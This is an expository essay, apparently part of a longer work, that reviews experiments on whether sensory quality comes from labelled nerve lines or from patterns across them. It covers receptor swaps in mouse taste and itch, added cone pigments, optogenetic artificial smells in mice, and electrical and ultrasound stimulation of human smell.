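On a mouse's tongue, cells with sweet receptors drive drinking and cells with bitter receptors drive rejection. In 2003 Grace Zhao, Charles Zuker, Nicholas Ryba and others gave the sweet cells a receptor from outside the taste system, an opioid receptor modified to respond only to a synthetic drug. Normal mice ignore the drug, but it attracted the engineered mice (Bradbury 2004, *Taste Perception*).

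Ken Mueller and others in the same group completed the comparison in 2005. *The neural processing of taste* (Lemon and Katz, 2007) summarises both studies. Mice with the drug receptor in their bitter cells avoided the drug, while mice with a bitter receptor in their sweet cells sought out the bitter chemicals that receptor detects.

The two drug experiments isolate the effect of cell type especially well, because the same molecule bound the same protein in both. Whether the mice accepted or refused the drug depended on which cells carried the protein. Normal mice could not taste the drug, so past associations are unlikely to explain the difference.

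The group had already shown that one type of cell could work without the others. Sweet, bitter and umami (savoury) cells all need an enzyme called PLCβ2 to pass on their signal, and mice without it respond to none of the three tastes. When the researchers restored the enzyme in bitter cells only, the mice regained only their response to bitter.

Delventhal and Carlson (2016), in *Bitter taste receptors confer diverse functions to neurons*, added bitter receptors to taste neurons in fruit flies and found that the same receptor had very different effects in different neurons. Some additions suppressed responses that the neuron already had. An animal's behaviour could therefore, in principle, change because the new receptor disturbed the old ones. This is less likely to explain the mice's behaviour, because they did not respond to the drug at all without the added receptor.

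A greater difficulty is that a mouse's attraction to the drug does not show that the drug tastes sweet. Mice also like umami, so the drug may taste sweet, savoury or merely pleasant to them. To find out, an experimenter could make a mouse ill after it drank sugar water, then see whether it also avoided the drug.

### Taste cells connected to the wrong fibres

The opposite experiment leaves every receptor in its usual cell and changes the nerve fibre that the cell excites. This is possible because taste cells live for only 5 to 20 days, so the fibres must keep connecting to new cells of the right type. In *Rewiring the taste system*, Lee, Macpherson and colleagues (2017) found that bitter cells attract bitter fibres with a guidance protein called SEMA3A, and sweet cells attract sweet fibres with another called SEMA7A. They then made mice in which the wrong cells produced these proteins.

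To see which cells each fibre had joined, the researchers recorded calcium signals from the fibres' cell bodies while applying five tastes to the tongue. In normal mice, over 90 per cent of the neurons responded to only one taste. When sweet cells produced SEMA3A, the share of neurons that responded to both sweet and bitter rose about sevenfold, to just over 20 per cent. In mice that also lacked working SEMA3A of their own, 70 per cent of the neurons that responded to bitter also responded to another taste, compared with 9 per cent in controls. Similarly, when bitter or sour cells produced SEMA7A, many sweet neurons began to respond to bitter or sour.

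The rewiring had a modest effect on behaviour. Lee and colleagues offered water and two strengths of quinine to the mice in which 70 per cent of bitter-responsive neurons had mixed responses. With four animals in the comparison, the engineered mice showed a weaker aversion than controls and did not distinguish moderate quinine from water. They had become less sensitive to bitter, but the paper does not report that they were attracted to it. The quinine may have tasted sweet to them, but it may also have tasted confused or just faint. Sweet cells in these mice had gained a connection to bitter fibres, so checking whether sugar now repelled the mice would be a better test of labelled lines.

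The Kavli Foundation's *How the Tongue Keeps Its Tastes Straight* describes the test differently. It says the mice had bitter cells that produced the sweet guidance protein, and it quotes Lee as saying that they "did not avoid the bitter water". Such mice would be better suited to the question, because their bitter cells excite sweet fibres. But their failure to avoid bitter water does not show that they sought it out.

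### The dispute over labelled lines in taste

The main alternative to labelled lines in taste is the across-fibre pattern theory, which holds that each fibre contributes to several tastes and the brain identifies a taste from the activity of all the fibres together. Carl Pfaffmann proposed it after he recorded from single taste fibres in cats and found little relation between the fibre types and human taste qualities. Hellekant (2024), in *Neuroscience of taste*, argues that cats were a misleading choice because they are insensitive to sugar and the tastes that matter to them are mostly those of amino acids in meat.

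Hellekant's own recordings come from marmosets, rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, whose taste is closer to ours. In marmosets, the fibres fell into sweet, sour and bitter clusters. Hellekant's best evidence comes from tests with miraculin, a berry protein that makes sour things taste sweet to people. After a dose, marmosets drank more than twice as much of the sour solutions as before. Acids now excited the sweet fibres almost as much as sweeteners did, while the sour fibres responded as before. Hellekant takes this as clear support for labelled lines, since the extra activity appeared in only one cluster. A pattern theorist can reply that extra activity in one cluster also changes the pattern across all of them.

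Lemon and Katz make a similar point about the engineered mice. Stimulating the sweet cells will send a "sweet" message to the brain whether the brain encodes it in a dedicated line or in a pattern across many neurons. The experiments establish the input and the animal's behavior, and both are consistent with either code.

Their evidence for patterns comes from further along the pathway, in the rat's brainstem. The neurons there that respond best to bitter chemicals respond just as well to moderate concentrations of table salt. If those neurons were a dedicated line for bitterness, salt should taste bitter. But rats that have learned a response to salt do not extend it to quinine, which is bitter, or the reverse, and they like moderately salty water. A single neuron's firing rate in the first second was also too variable to identify a taste, but the relative rates of several neurons differed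 from one taste to another. The pattern of firing across neurons therefore contains information about the taste, though nobody knows whether the brain uses it.

Zuker's group has also traced the taste pathways into the cortex. According to Columbia University, mice sometimes tasted real sweet, bitter and salty chemicals, and at other times a laser activated the sweet or bitter area of their cortex. They behaved the same way in both cases. Activity in those areas is therefore probably enough to produce the response, but each area contains many neurons, and the light could be starting a pattern of activity among them.

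Bradbury (2004) quotes the taste researcher Linda Bartoshuk calling the pattern theory "an interesting historical footnote", at least for the tongue and its nerves, though two others in the same article still saw a role for patterns. Behrens and Schaefer (2025), in *Bitter taste receptors*, describe the dispute as "more or less settled" and say that most researchers accept labelled lines as at least the dominant pathway. They also mention recent evidence for a group of taste cells that respond to sweet, bitter and umami alike.

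That seems fair for the tongue and the first nerve fibres. Even there, Lee and colleagues got their figure of over 90 per cent using only one strength of each taste, and an earlier study they cite found that a fibre's selectivity varies with the strength of the stimulus. The case for labelled lines is weaker in the brainstem, because so many neurons there respond to several tastes.

### Capsaicin that itches

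Sweet and bitter differ in valence as well as quality, so when an experiment turns avoidance into approach, it is hard to tell whether valence or quality has changed. Itch and pain make a better test because both are unpleasant, but a mouse scratches an itch and wipes or licks a painful spot.

Capsaicin, the hot ingredient in chillies, causes burning pain by exciting TRPV1, a receptor that many sensory neurons carry. In 2013 Liang Han and others took mice that lacked TRPV1 and restored it only in neurons with MrgprA3, a receptor for the malaria drug chloroquine, which causes itching as a side effect. To target these neurons, they engineered mice to make a gene-switching enzyme wherever the MrgprA3 gene was active, a method that *The functional and anatomical dissection of somatosensory subpopulations using mouse genetics* describes. These neurons end only in the outermost layer of the skin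 and respond to several itch-inducing chemicals, according to *Advances in understanding itching and scratching*.

The 2026 review *Sensory Neuroimmunology* reports that these mice showed signs of itch, not pain, when they received capsaicin. Destroying the neurons in other mice reduced the scratching that chloroquine and other itch-inducing substances normally cause.

Han's team used the same molecule and receptor protein as in ordinary capsaicin pain, and changed only which neurons carried the protein. They again measured behaviour, but this time one unpleasant response, scratching, replaced another. This is the closest any of the receptor experiments comes to showing a change of quality, but it is not conclusive, because scratching can be a reflex. Charles Sherrington found more than a century ago that a dog will scratch even after its spinal cord has been cut off from its brain.

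The result also suggests that a line's effect depends on activity in other lines. In normal mice, some of the itch neurons also respond to capsaicin, but capsaicin causes pain. Activity in the itch neurons produced scratching only when the pain neurons were inactive.

### New pigments in the eye

In the worm, taste and itch experiments, a new stimulus triggered an existing response. Adding a new receptor to the eye can instead let an animal distinguish things that used to look the same.

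Mice normally have two cone pigments, one most sensitive to ultraviolet and one to green light. In 2007 Gerald Jacobs and others replaced the gene for the green-sensitive pigment with the gene for the human long-wavelength pigment. This pigment gene is on the X chromosome, and each cell in a female uses only one of her two X chromosomes. Females with one mouse gene and one human gene therefore had some cones with each pigment, mixed together. Some of these females learned to tell apart coloured lights that ordinary mice confused.

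For example, suppose the brightness of a green light and a red light is adjusted so that each produces a response of 0.4 in the mouse's green-sensitive cones and 0 in its ultraviolet cones (these numbers are invented). An ordinary mouse gets (0, 0.4) from both lights and cannot tell them apart. If the human pigment responds at 0.3 to the green light and 0.9 to the red, a mouse with all three pigments gets (0, 0.4, 0.3) from the green light and (0, 0.4, 0.9) from the red.

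Katherine Mancuso and others showed in 2009 that an animal can use the extra pigment even if it first receives it as an adult. They used a virus to deliver the human long-wavelength pigment gene to the retinas of two adult male squirrel monkeys that had been red-green colour-blind from birth. After about five months, the monkeys began to pass colour tests they had failed before treatment.

In both experiments the researchers changed the protein in some cones without changing the wiring, then measured discrimination. The new protein clearly affected discrimination, but probably only because it made some cones respond differently from their neighbours. A tiny coloured filter over half the cones might have had the same effect. The results are also hard to explain with a simple labelled-line theory, because the visual system used the new contrast even though the altered cones had no dedicated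 line for a third pigment.

It is unclear whether the animals saw new colours. Jacobs and others wrote of a new dimension of sensory experience, but the monkeys might have seen the new differences as differences between the blues and yellows they already saw. A treated person could say which, but the 2024 review *Dyschromatopsia* reports that researchers are still exploring gene therapy for red-green colour blindness and that there is no effective treatment yet.

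### A nose with one main receptor

If contrast between lines matters, removing it should make a stimulus hard to recognise, however strongly the stimulus excites the receptors. In 2008 Alexander Fleischmann and others made mice that nearly lack this contrast. More than 95 per cent of the sensory cells in their noses carry one receptor, M71, and cells with other receptors are about twenty times rarer than usual. Acetophenone, which binds strongly to M71, excites most of the glomeruli in these mice. Most other odorants produce no detectable response in any glomerulus.

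Roland, Jordan and colleagues (2016), in *Massive normalization of olfactory bulb output in mice with a 'monoclonal nose'*, repeated the original behavioural test with 15 new mice of this kind. Each mouse had to lick after one stimulus and not after another, over ten blocks of 20 trials. None reached 75 per cent correct when choosing between acetophenone and the odourless oil used to dilute it, although one would expect acetophenone to be the easiest smell for these mice. All 15 succeeded with ethyl acetate, which does not activate M71, whether the alternative was the oil or another odorant.

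*Minority odors get equal say* (Gupta and Bhalla, 2016) compares this to seeing a small green leaf through a bright purple haze, except that the mouse notices the leaf and hardly notices the haze.

This could happen if the olfactory bulb passes on each line's share of the total activity. Suppose there are ten lines. Ethyl acetate excites only one of them, and very weakly, at 0.05, so that line has 100 per cent of the activity and stands out. Acetophenone excites all ten at 1.0, so each has 10 per cent and none stands out.

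The recordings broadly fit this account. Roland and colleagues found that weak acetophenone excited about the same proportion of the bulb's output cells in the engineered mice as in normal ones, even though the engineered mice's bulbs received far more input. Inhibitory cells around the glomeruli seem to have offset much of the excess. Over 48 per cent of them responded to acetophenone in the engineered mice, compared with about 11 per cent in normal ones. This compensation failed at higher doses. When the odorant was a hundred times stronger, half the output cells responded in the engineered mice, compared with about a fifth in normal ones.

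The result counts against both simple theories. If the M71 protein fixed the quality of acetophenone, these mice should have had a stronger version of the usual smell. If activity in M71's usual glomeruli were enough to signal acetophenone, that signal should still have worked, because those glomeruli were presumably active along with the others. The failure makes more sense if the brain compares activity across different lines.

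The engineered mice could not use acetophenone to solve the licking task, but they must have detected something. Mice sniff faster when they meet a new odour and lose interest when it returns. Roland and colleagues found that the engineered mice did both with acetophenone, and that their first response was about as large as that of normal mice.

Timing may be part of the explanation. Acetophenone inhibited the engineered mice's output cells for an unusually long time and left their voltage rising and falling strongly with each sniff. This after-effect could make odour trials and blank trials hard to distinguish when they follow each other closely. The output cells also responded less consistently from one trial to the next, but this was true of all 13 odorants tested, including ones the mice could discriminate, so it cannot explain why they failed with acetophenone in particular. The engineering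 also confounded the effects of the receptor with those of the nerve pathway, because it changed the receptor in most cells and destroyed the normal map of glomeruli.

### From five tastes to thousands of smells

None of these experiments supports the idea that a receptor's shape, or the way it binds, gives a chemical its quality. The receptor matters because it determines what can excite a nerve pathway and how that pathway differs from others. The pathway probably determines quality more fully in some senses than in others.

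Taste is the most favourable case for labelled lines. It has about five qualities, each with its own class of cells, so activating all the sweet cells reproduces most or all of the signal that sugar sends. Smell has a combinatorial code, so moving one receptor to another line would alter only one of many inputs, and it is hard to predict how much that would change a smell as complex as coffee. Lee and colleagues also point out that taste receptors have no essential role in guiding the wiring. Odorant receptors do, so moving one could change the wiring as well. Researchers can avoid this problem by bypassing the receptors and stimulating the glomeruli directly with light.

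Most of the results concern valence because worms and mice approach or retreat from odors without training, and researchers can count how many do so. But when a worm detects diacetyl through its AWB neurons and retreats, it may sense the odor as 2-nonanone, as some other repellent, or only as something to avoid.

The association view has difficulty explaining why the worms fled without training, and the taste and itch responses also look innate. At least some of a line's meaning must therefore be in place before learning begins. These experiments do not settle what would happen to the coffee drinker with swapped receptors, because they tested the animals' existing responses to the moved signal. They did not pair the signal with new consequences for months to see whether its old meaning would fade.

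## Artificial smells in mice

In optogenetics, researchers use genetic engineering or a virus to make chosen neurons produce a light-sensitive protein. Light of the right wavelength then makes those neurons fire, even with no odorant in the air.

Because the light bypasses the receptors, neither a molecule nor the way it binds can explain the mouse's response. The experimenter controls which nerve lines or cortical cells are active, when, and what happens to the mouse afterwards. The main measure is still the mouse's behaviour.

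### What a mouse can tell from one glomerulus

In 2013 Matthew Smear, Dmitry Rinberg and others tested mice that had the light-sensitive protein only in cells carrying the receptor M72. According to the review *Illuminating odors*, the mice were extremely good at detecting light on the M72 glomerulus and noticed it even against a strong background odour. They could also tell strong from weak light, and light early in a sniff from light later in it.

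A single line can therefore carry information about strength and timing, as well as which receptor type is active. But these tests show only that mice can tell the stimuli apart. A mouse that licks for early light and not for late light may be perceiving two different smells, or one smell that starts at different times.

### From light to a real odour

A mouse might not perceive light on a glomerulus as a smell. One way to find out is to train the mouse to associate the light with something, then test whether it responds the same way to a real odour. Vetere, Tran and colleagues (2019) did this in *Memory formation in the absence of experience*, using M72, which responds to acetophenone, which smells of cherry blossom.

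Researchers first paired light on the M72 glomerulus with a foot shock ten times. Scientific American's *A Successful Artificial Memory Has Been Created* reports that the mice later avoided acetophenone, although they had never smelled it. The other odour in the test chamber was carvone, which smells of caraway and does not excite M72.

The team then replaced the shock with light as well, stimulating one of two inputs to the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region involved in reward and aversion. The mice learned to avoid or prefer acetophenone, depending on which input the light stimulated.

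Nothing in the training connected the light with acetophenone. Both activated the same nerve line, and that was enough for the mice to treat one like the other, as expected of a labelled line.

However, acetophenone also excites other glomeruli, so the light reproduced only part of the pattern that the odour produces. The mice may have recognised this shared part without the light smelling of cherry blossom to them. Similarly, someone who had learned to dread a single piano note might flinch at a chord that contained it, even though the chord sounded different.

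### A smell made of six spots

A real odour excites its glomeruli in a particular order. In 2020, Edmund Chong, Rinberg and others built a simplified version of such a pattern in mice. The mice were a strain called OMP-ChR2-YFP, according to the review *Olfactory Optogenetics*. These mice have the light-sensitive protein in mature sensory cells of every receptor type, so light on any part of the bulb's surface can excite the nerve endings there.

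Each artificial odour consisted of six spots of light on the bulb, one after another. Each spot covered one to three glomeruli, according to Science News' *How to make a mouse smell a smell that doesn’t actually exist*. Chong (2020), in *Synthetic odors created by activating brain cells help neuroscientists*, reports that each mouse had its own randomly generated target. Over several weeks, the mouse learned to lick for water when it detected the target and to ignore other random patterns. Mice learned this about as quickly as they learn to tell real smells apart.

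The researchers then altered the target by replacing a spot, changing the order or delaying part of the sequence, and measured how often the mice still recognised it. In the table, each letter stands for a spot, and G is a spot that was not in the target.

| Pattern | Order of spots | Recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A B C D E F | as trained |
| First spot changed | G B C D E F | up to 30 per cent lower |
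| Last spot changed | A B C D E G | as little as 5 per cent lower |
| Early spots swapped | B A C D E F | larger fall |
| Late spots swapped | A B C D F E | smaller fall |

The two percentages come from NYU Langone Health, and Science News reports the difference between early and late swaps. Delays early in the sequence also impaired recognition more than delays near the end.

Suppose the spots come on 40 milliseconds apart (an invented figure), with A at 0 and B at 40. In the early swap, B comes on at 0 and A at 40. The same six spots still light up, so a brain that registered only which glomeruli had been active would treat the new pattern as the target. The mice were worse at recognising it, so the order must be part of what they had learned.

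The early swap did more harm than swapping E and F, even though each swap moved one spot 40 milliseconds later and another 40 milliseconds earlier. The first spots therefore carried more weight. This fits the primacy theory, which holds that the first receptors to respond largely determine an odour's identity. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Experiment Tricks Mice Into Smelling Things That Aren’t There*, Rinberg suggested that in a real smell these may be the receptors that the molecules excite most strongly.

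The early spots may matter more simply because a mouse that wants its water decides whether to lick before the last spots appear. Changes to the last spots would then have little effect on its choice, even if they changed the smell. An experimenter could test this by making the mouse wait until the sequence had finished and rewarding it for noticing differences at the end.

Recognition also fell gradually, with the mice licking less often the more of the pattern the researchers changed. Chong infers that a slightly altered version of the brain activity for an orange would still smell similar, perhaps of citrus. Quality-space theory would predict this, since it holds that similar patterns produce similar smells. But an average over many trials can fall gradually even if no single experience is intermediate. A mouse that licks on 70 per cent of trials may smell something partly like the target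 each time, or it may recognise the target fully on most trials and miss it on the rest.

The experiment varied which nerve lines were active and when, without using odorants, and measured trained behaviour. It gives good evidence that a mouse can use a timed pattern across glomeruli to identify a stimulus. In Scientific American's *The Brain Interprets Smell like the Notes of a Song*, Rinberg said that "we have no idea what the mice are actually smelling". Researchers have to turn to electrical stimulation of the bulb in people to get a description in words.

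Researchers could get better evidence from mice by recording the pattern of activity that a real odour produces, replaying it with light and testing whether a mouse trained on the odour responds to the copy. Chong described this in 2020 as the next step. Vetere and colleagues had done a partial version in reverse, training mice with light on a single glomerulus and then testing them with an odour.

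### An arbitrary set of cortical cells

The piriform cortex is a better place than the bulb to test learned association, because it has no known map of which cells represent which odours. In 2011 Gloria Choi, Richard Axel and others put the light-sensitive protein in an arbitrary set of piriform neurons, not chosen to match any odour.

The mice learned to flee from the light alone after it had been paired with a shock, and to approach after it had been paired with a reward. They could also distinguish the activation of two different sets of neurons and learn a separate response to each.

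The artificial-smell experiments in mice are the strongest animal evidence for learned association. In the worm and taste experiments, the nerve pathway already tended to produce approach or avoidance. Here the experimenters activated cortical cells directly, bypassing the odorant, the receptor and the bulb, and chose the cells more or less at random. Whether a set of cells came to drive approach or avoidance depended on what had followed its activity. It is hard to see how a fixed label on the cells could explain that.

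The result supports premise 6 of the argument for coding and association, the claim that learning sets a pattern's relations to the rest of mental life. But the relation that changed was between the pattern and a reward or a shock, so the mice may have learned only valence. A rat that has heard a tone before each shock will freeze when it hears the tone, but nobody supposes that the tone now sounds like a different one. The light in Choi's experiment may likewise have produced some quality from the first flash, and the mice came to like or fear that quality. Or the light may have produced nothing that resembled a smell.

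The same ambiguity applies to the coffee drinker with swapped receptors. In Choi's mice, even an arbitrary pattern acquired a meaning, so a new pattern could plausibly come to mean breakfast to the coffee drinker. That doesn't settle whether it would also come to smell as coffee used to. Testing which real odours a mouse confuses with the light, before and after training, might help answer this. If pairing the light with food made the mouse confuse it with food odours, and not just approach it, then learning would have moved the pattern within the mouse's quality space.

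### Mixtures that lose their effect

Mice approach the smell of peanut butter and avoid the smell of predator urine without training. An obvious explanation is that each of these odours has its own pathway from particular receptors to the parts of the brain that control approach or avoidance. If other odours could not interfere with these pathways, adding a second smell should not change the reaction.

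Qiang Qiu, Ron Yu and others tested this prediction in 2021. According to Neuroscience News, a device counted how often each mouse poked its nose into a scented cone. Mice visited the cone often when the odour was attractive and avoided it when the odour was aversive. Adding a neutral odour eliminated both reactions. More surprisingly, mixing two attractive odours or two aversive ones did too.

In recordings from the bulb, the glomeruli still responded to each component, so the second odour is unlikely to have simply masked the first. The change came one step later, in the output cells, where signals from different glomeruli interact.

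Suppose odour P makes three output cells fire at rates of 4, 0 and 1, and odour Q makes them fire at 0, 3 and 1 (invented numbers). If the cells only added their inputs, the mixture would produce 4, 3 and 2, and a later stage could detect both odours. If the cells also inhibit one another, the mixture might produce 1, 1 and 3, which does not resemble that sum. Qiu's team found a change of this general kind. A linear decoder, which adds up weighted firing rates, could identify the separate odours from the responses of the glomeruli but not from those of the output cells. Brain areas linked to odour preference also responded less to the mixtures. Presenting the two odours at slightly different times made them separable again.

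The Stowers Institute, where the team works, says the mouse brain apparently perceived the mixture as a new odour. That is a reasonable guess, and the change would resemble the way indole loses its faecal smell in coffee. But the study varied the odorants and measured spontaneous behaviour and neural activity. These results don't show whether the mice stopped smelling peanut butter or smelled it along with something unfamiliar and became cautious. A generalisation test, which would check whether mice trained to lick for peanut butter also lick for the mixture, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

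Mixing cannot always erase an innate reaction, since mice react innately to peanut butter and predator urine, which are both mixtures. The brain must respond to some combinations as wholes. A code that uses the pattern across many lines explains this more easily than one insulated line for each reaction.

### Odours with pathways of their own

Some of the best evidence for dedicated lines in smell comes from fruit flies and geosmin, the chemical that gives damp earth its smell. Its presence on food is a sign that harmful microbes may be growing there. In 2012 Marcus Stensmyr and others found that geosmin excites a single class of sensory neuron, which connects to a glomerulus called DA2. Activating DA2 is enough to make flies keep away, and this signal overrides attractive odours. Qiu's mice, by contrast, lost their aversion when even a neutral odour was added to the mixture.

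Flies seem to have another such pathway for the smell of parasitic wasps, which lay their eggs in fly larvae and can infect up to 80 per cent of them. Ebrahim, Dweck and colleagues (2015), in *Drosophila Avoids Parasitoids by Sensing Their Semiochemicals via a Dedicated Olfactory Circuit*, traced the flies' avoidance to one highly specific type of sensory neuron.

*Differential Coding of Fruit, Leaf, and Microbial Odours*, a 2025 study, used a much stronger dose of geosmin and found activity in several other glomeruli but none in DA2. A line may therefore be dedicated to an odorant only over a certain range of concentrations. Species also differ in whether geosmin attracts or repels them. Yellow fever mosquitoes detect it through a single channel, much as flies do, but *Geosmin Attracts Aedes aegypti Mosquitoes to Oviposition Sites* shows that they seek it out when laying eggs. The molecule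 and the narrow tuning are the same, so the difference probably lies in what the channel connects to further along the pathway.

In mice, the usual candidates for receptors that trigger innate responses are the trace amine-associated receptors (TAARs), which number only 14 and detect amines in sources such as urine. In *Combinatorial effects of odorants on mouse behavior* (2016), Saraiva, Kondoh and colleagues note that a few TAARs are linked to innate attraction or aversion, which suggests hard-wired circuits. In 2013, Adam Dewan and others deleted one, TAAR4, and the mice no longer avoided low concentrations of certain amines or the smell of predator urine.

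This result fits a dedicated line for danger, but the mice may also have lost some of their aversion because they were worse at detecting the odour. *Single olfactory receptors set odor detection thresholds* later found that mice without TAAR4 were about seven times less sensitive to phenylethylamine, the amine that this receptor detects best. Deleting a receptor can show only that the mouse needs it, so testing whether its line is enough to cause aversion requires activating that line.

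Saito, Nishizumi and colleagues (2017), in *Immobility responses are induced by photoactivation of single glomerular species*, activated one such line with light. They looked for a receptor that responded strongly to TMT, a chemical in fox scent that makes mice both freeze and run away, and to little else. They chose Olfr1019, put the light-sensitive protein into the cells that carry this receptor and shone light on the bulb. Without any training, the mice crouched and held their whiskers still. Light on M72 had no such effect, although mice can learn to use M72 as a signal. The brain evidently handles the two lines differently before any learning.

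The light reproduced only part of the reaction to a fox, however. The mice froze but did not clearly try to escape, and their stress hormones rose much less than with TMT. Mice without Olfr1019 froze less when they smelled TMT but still avoided it. One pathway therefore seems to produce one component of the response, while others produce the rest. If a mouse experiences fox scent as a whole, stimulating the Olfr1019 neurons with light may also produce only part of that experience.

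### Dedicated lines without insulation

The fibres that respond to fox scent may run to fixed places in the brain and still have their signal altered on the way by other active lines. Saito and colleagues activated a single line, so little other activity interfered and its innate effect appeared. When Qiu's mice smelled a mixture, many lines were active together, and the bulb's output changed before it reached the areas that control approach and avoidance. The two results would conflict only if every innate line had to work in isolation.

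The wiring beyond the bulb also allows fixed and flexible responses to coexist. The bulb's output cells send signals in parallel to the piriform cortex, where they spread widely, and to the cortical amygdala, which is involved in innate reactions to odours. In the amygdala, fibres from a given glomerulus end in much the same place in every mouse.

Howe, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits*, recorded from 345 neurons in the cortical amygdala while 13 mice smelled two attractive, two neutral and two aversive odours. The combined activity of many cells showed which odour was present but did not group the odours by whether mice like them. Yet when the researchers activated the cells with light, those at the front of the area produced avoidance and those at the back produced attraction. The front cells connect mainly to the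 medial amygdala and the back cells mainly to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward.

This is a plausible way to combine the two theories, with a population code for the odour's identity and fixed output routes for its valence. The absence of a valence signal should be interpreted with some caution. The mice's heads were fixed in place during the recordings and the animals showed no reliable approach or avoidance, so the odours may not have had their usual effect on them.

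Even the fixed routes depend on early life. In a second study from 2021, Qiu, Yu and others exposed young mice to phenylethylamine, a compound also found in bobcat urine, while they were still with their mothers. As adults, these mice did not show the usual aversion to it. According to Neuroscience News, Yu attributes this to the pups having learned that the smell was harmless. But the exposure had also made the sensory cells' fibres spread more widely than usual, so the study cannot show whether learning or this change in the nerve pathway removed the aversion.

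The same team silenced the sensory neurons of other mice early in life. As adults, those mice had lost their innate preferences, but they could still detect odours, tell them apart and recognise them almost as well as normal mice. Innate attraction and aversion to smells are therefore largely separable from the ability to identify them.

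## Direct stimulation in people who can say what they feel

Mice can learn to respond to an artificial pattern in the olfactory bulb, but unlike people, they cannot describe what they smell. Researchers have used electricity to stimulate the human sense of smell since the nineteenth century. The studies are small, often with fewer than ten people, and many of the subjects had epilepsy. Experiments on touch and colour are much more precise, because researchers can stimulate a single nerve fibre in the wrist or a single light-sensitive cell in the eye.

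### Electricity in the nose and the brain

The earliest studies put an electrode inside the nose. *Future therapeutic strategies for olfactory disorders* (Gunder, Dörig and colleagues, 2023) describes one from 1886 in which two of four volunteers reported the smell of a match. In 1973 Uziel tested 21 people with a silver electrode. Five smelled almond, three smelled something burnt and one smelled vanilla. But the smells came only when the electrode was positive, and an electrode with a different coating produced only pain. The silver electrode may have released chlorine, in which case these people were smelling an ordinary odorant.

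The largest study, by Weiss and others in 2016, produced no smells in its 60 volunteers. Yet the current was getting through, because brain scans of 20 of the volunteers showed a response in the primary olfactory cortex, and the current made real rose and chocolate odours less pleasant. Activity in the olfactory cortex is therefore not always enough to produce a smell. Gunder and colleagues still conclude that most studies of this kind show that current in the nose can produce a smell. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a 2026 review, says that it does not do so reliably, which fits the results better.

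Stimulation further along the pathway has worked more often. Surgeons who treat epilepsy sometimes stimulate an awake patient's brain to learn what each area does before removing any of it. In 1954 Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper reported that current applied to the olfactory bulb made patients smell burnt rubber or manure. Kumar, Juhasz and colleagues (2012), in *Olfactory hallucinations elicited by electrical stimulation via subdural electrodes*, tested 16 children and teenagers with electrodes on the surface of the brain. Eleven smelled something, but only when the current was close to the bulb or the tract of fibres leading from it. Nine of the smells were unpleasant, such as smoke or garbage, and two were pleasant, such as strawberry.

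It is not clear why so many of these smells are foul. First Nerve's *A Stimulating Look at Olfactory Hallucinations* (2012) suggests that the current excites cells without any pattern, like fists on piano keys. The current may instead set off the patient's own seizure activity. Few seizures involve a smell, but when they do, it is usually unpleasant. *The Piriform Cortex and Human Focal Epilepsy* describes a patient who noticed the same rotten smell when surgeons stimulated the amygdala as during ordinary seizures.

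In 2020 Bérard and others stimulated the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex in eight people with epilepsy, and five reported pleasant smells, including lemon, perfume and coffee. In three of the five, changing the strength of the current changed the smell. The electrode stayed in place, so the most likely reason is that a stronger current excited more cells and produced a different pattern of activity. It is less certain which cells these were, because some of the electrodes were in the groove that holds the olfactory tract, and Kumar's team produced no smells when they stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex further out.

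Stimulating other sites produces a smell only occasionally. Gunder and colleagues cite a study of 221 patients with electrodes in the insula, a fold of cortex that also responds to taste, in which only six stimulations produced a smell. In another study, stimulating the thalamus gave one person a vague smell reminiscent of South Dakota. *Stimulating and Recording Brain Signals in an Olfactory Context* (Mignot, Weise and colleagues, 2026) reports that one patient smelled spinach when current reached the amygdala, and another smelled something disgusting but unfamiliar when it reached the tip of the temporal lobe. Sham stimulation, with the current at zero, produced nothing. But the team gave each real stimulation only once, and earlier work on the amygdala did not consistently get the same result twice in the same patient.

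All these studies varied brain activity without using an odorant, and relied on what people said they smelled. They show that a person can smell coffee or burnt rubber when no molecule has bound to a receptor. Few of them tested whether the same place in the brain gave the same smell again, so they do not show that a particular place stands for a particular smell.

### An electrode beside the olfactory bulb

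Holbrook, Puram and colleagues (2019), in *Induction of smell through transethmoid electrical stimulation of the olfactory bulb*, tested five people without epilepsy, aged 43 to 72, who could smell normally and had already had sinus surgery. The surgery had opened a route to the thin bone beneath the bulb, so the doctors could place an electrode against the bone without cutting into the skull. They tried three positions and raised the current from 1 to 20 milliamps.

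Three of the five smelled something. According to Mass. Eye and Ear's *Electrical Stimulation in the Nose Induces Sense of Smell in Human Subjects*, their descriptions included onion, antiseptic, sour and fruity. Holbrook's team then used medication to temporarily block these three people's sense of smell and repeated the stimulation, and the smells came back. This matters because of the chlorine in Uziel's study, since people who could not smell should not have detected an odorant released by the electrode.

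The team also recorded electrical responses from the cortex, hoping for evidence of the smell that did not depend on what people reported. The recordings provided none, so the result rests on three people's descriptions. The study shows that the bulb can produce a smell without input from the nose. Even if the descriptions are accurate, though, it cannot show which pattern of glomeruli produces the smell of onion, because the current probably spread over many glomeruli at once.

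### Four smells from ultrasound

In November 2025 a small group in San Francisco reported producing smells with ultrasound, without an electrode. Their blog post, *We Induced Smells With Ultrasound* (Chizhov, Yan-Huang and colleagues, 2025), describes holding an ultrasound probe against the forehead and aiming it down at the olfactory bulb. They could not aim through the nose because the air in it blocks ultrasound. The probe sent short bursts at 300 kilohertz, focused about 39 millimetres away.

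The subjects were Lev Chizhov and Albert Yan-Huang themselves. Both reported the same four sensations as the beam's focus moved: fresh air, garbage, ozone and a campfire. The garbage and campfire smells were strong enough to seem to come from something nearby. When Yan-Huang first smelled garbage, he felt as if a garbage truck were driving into the room. Fresh air and ozone were fainter, came on slowly and sometimes brought a tingling in the face, which the group thought was probably a placebo effect. In one blind trial, Thomas Ribeiro chose where to aim the beam and Chizhov named the smell. The post links to a video of the trial but gives no score.

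If the smells depend on where the beam points, this would be the best evidence so far that different parts of the human bulb produce different qualities. One reason for doubt is that the two subjects had built the device and knew which four smells to expect. Another is that the beam was very wide compared with the bulb, which is only 6 to 14 millimetres long. The spots for fresh air and campfire were about 3.5 millimetres apart, which the group put at 40 per cent of the width of the focus. The focus was therefore about 9 millimetres across, and the areas it covered at the two spots overlapped by 60 per cent of that width.

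A beam of that width could easily have reached tissue outside the olfactory bulb. The orbitofrontal cortex lies just above the bulb, and the electrical studies suggest that current there can produce smells too. Stimulating the trigeminal nerve might account for some of the ozone sensation and the tingling. The group used a brain scan to aim the beam for Chizhov but not for Yan-Huang.

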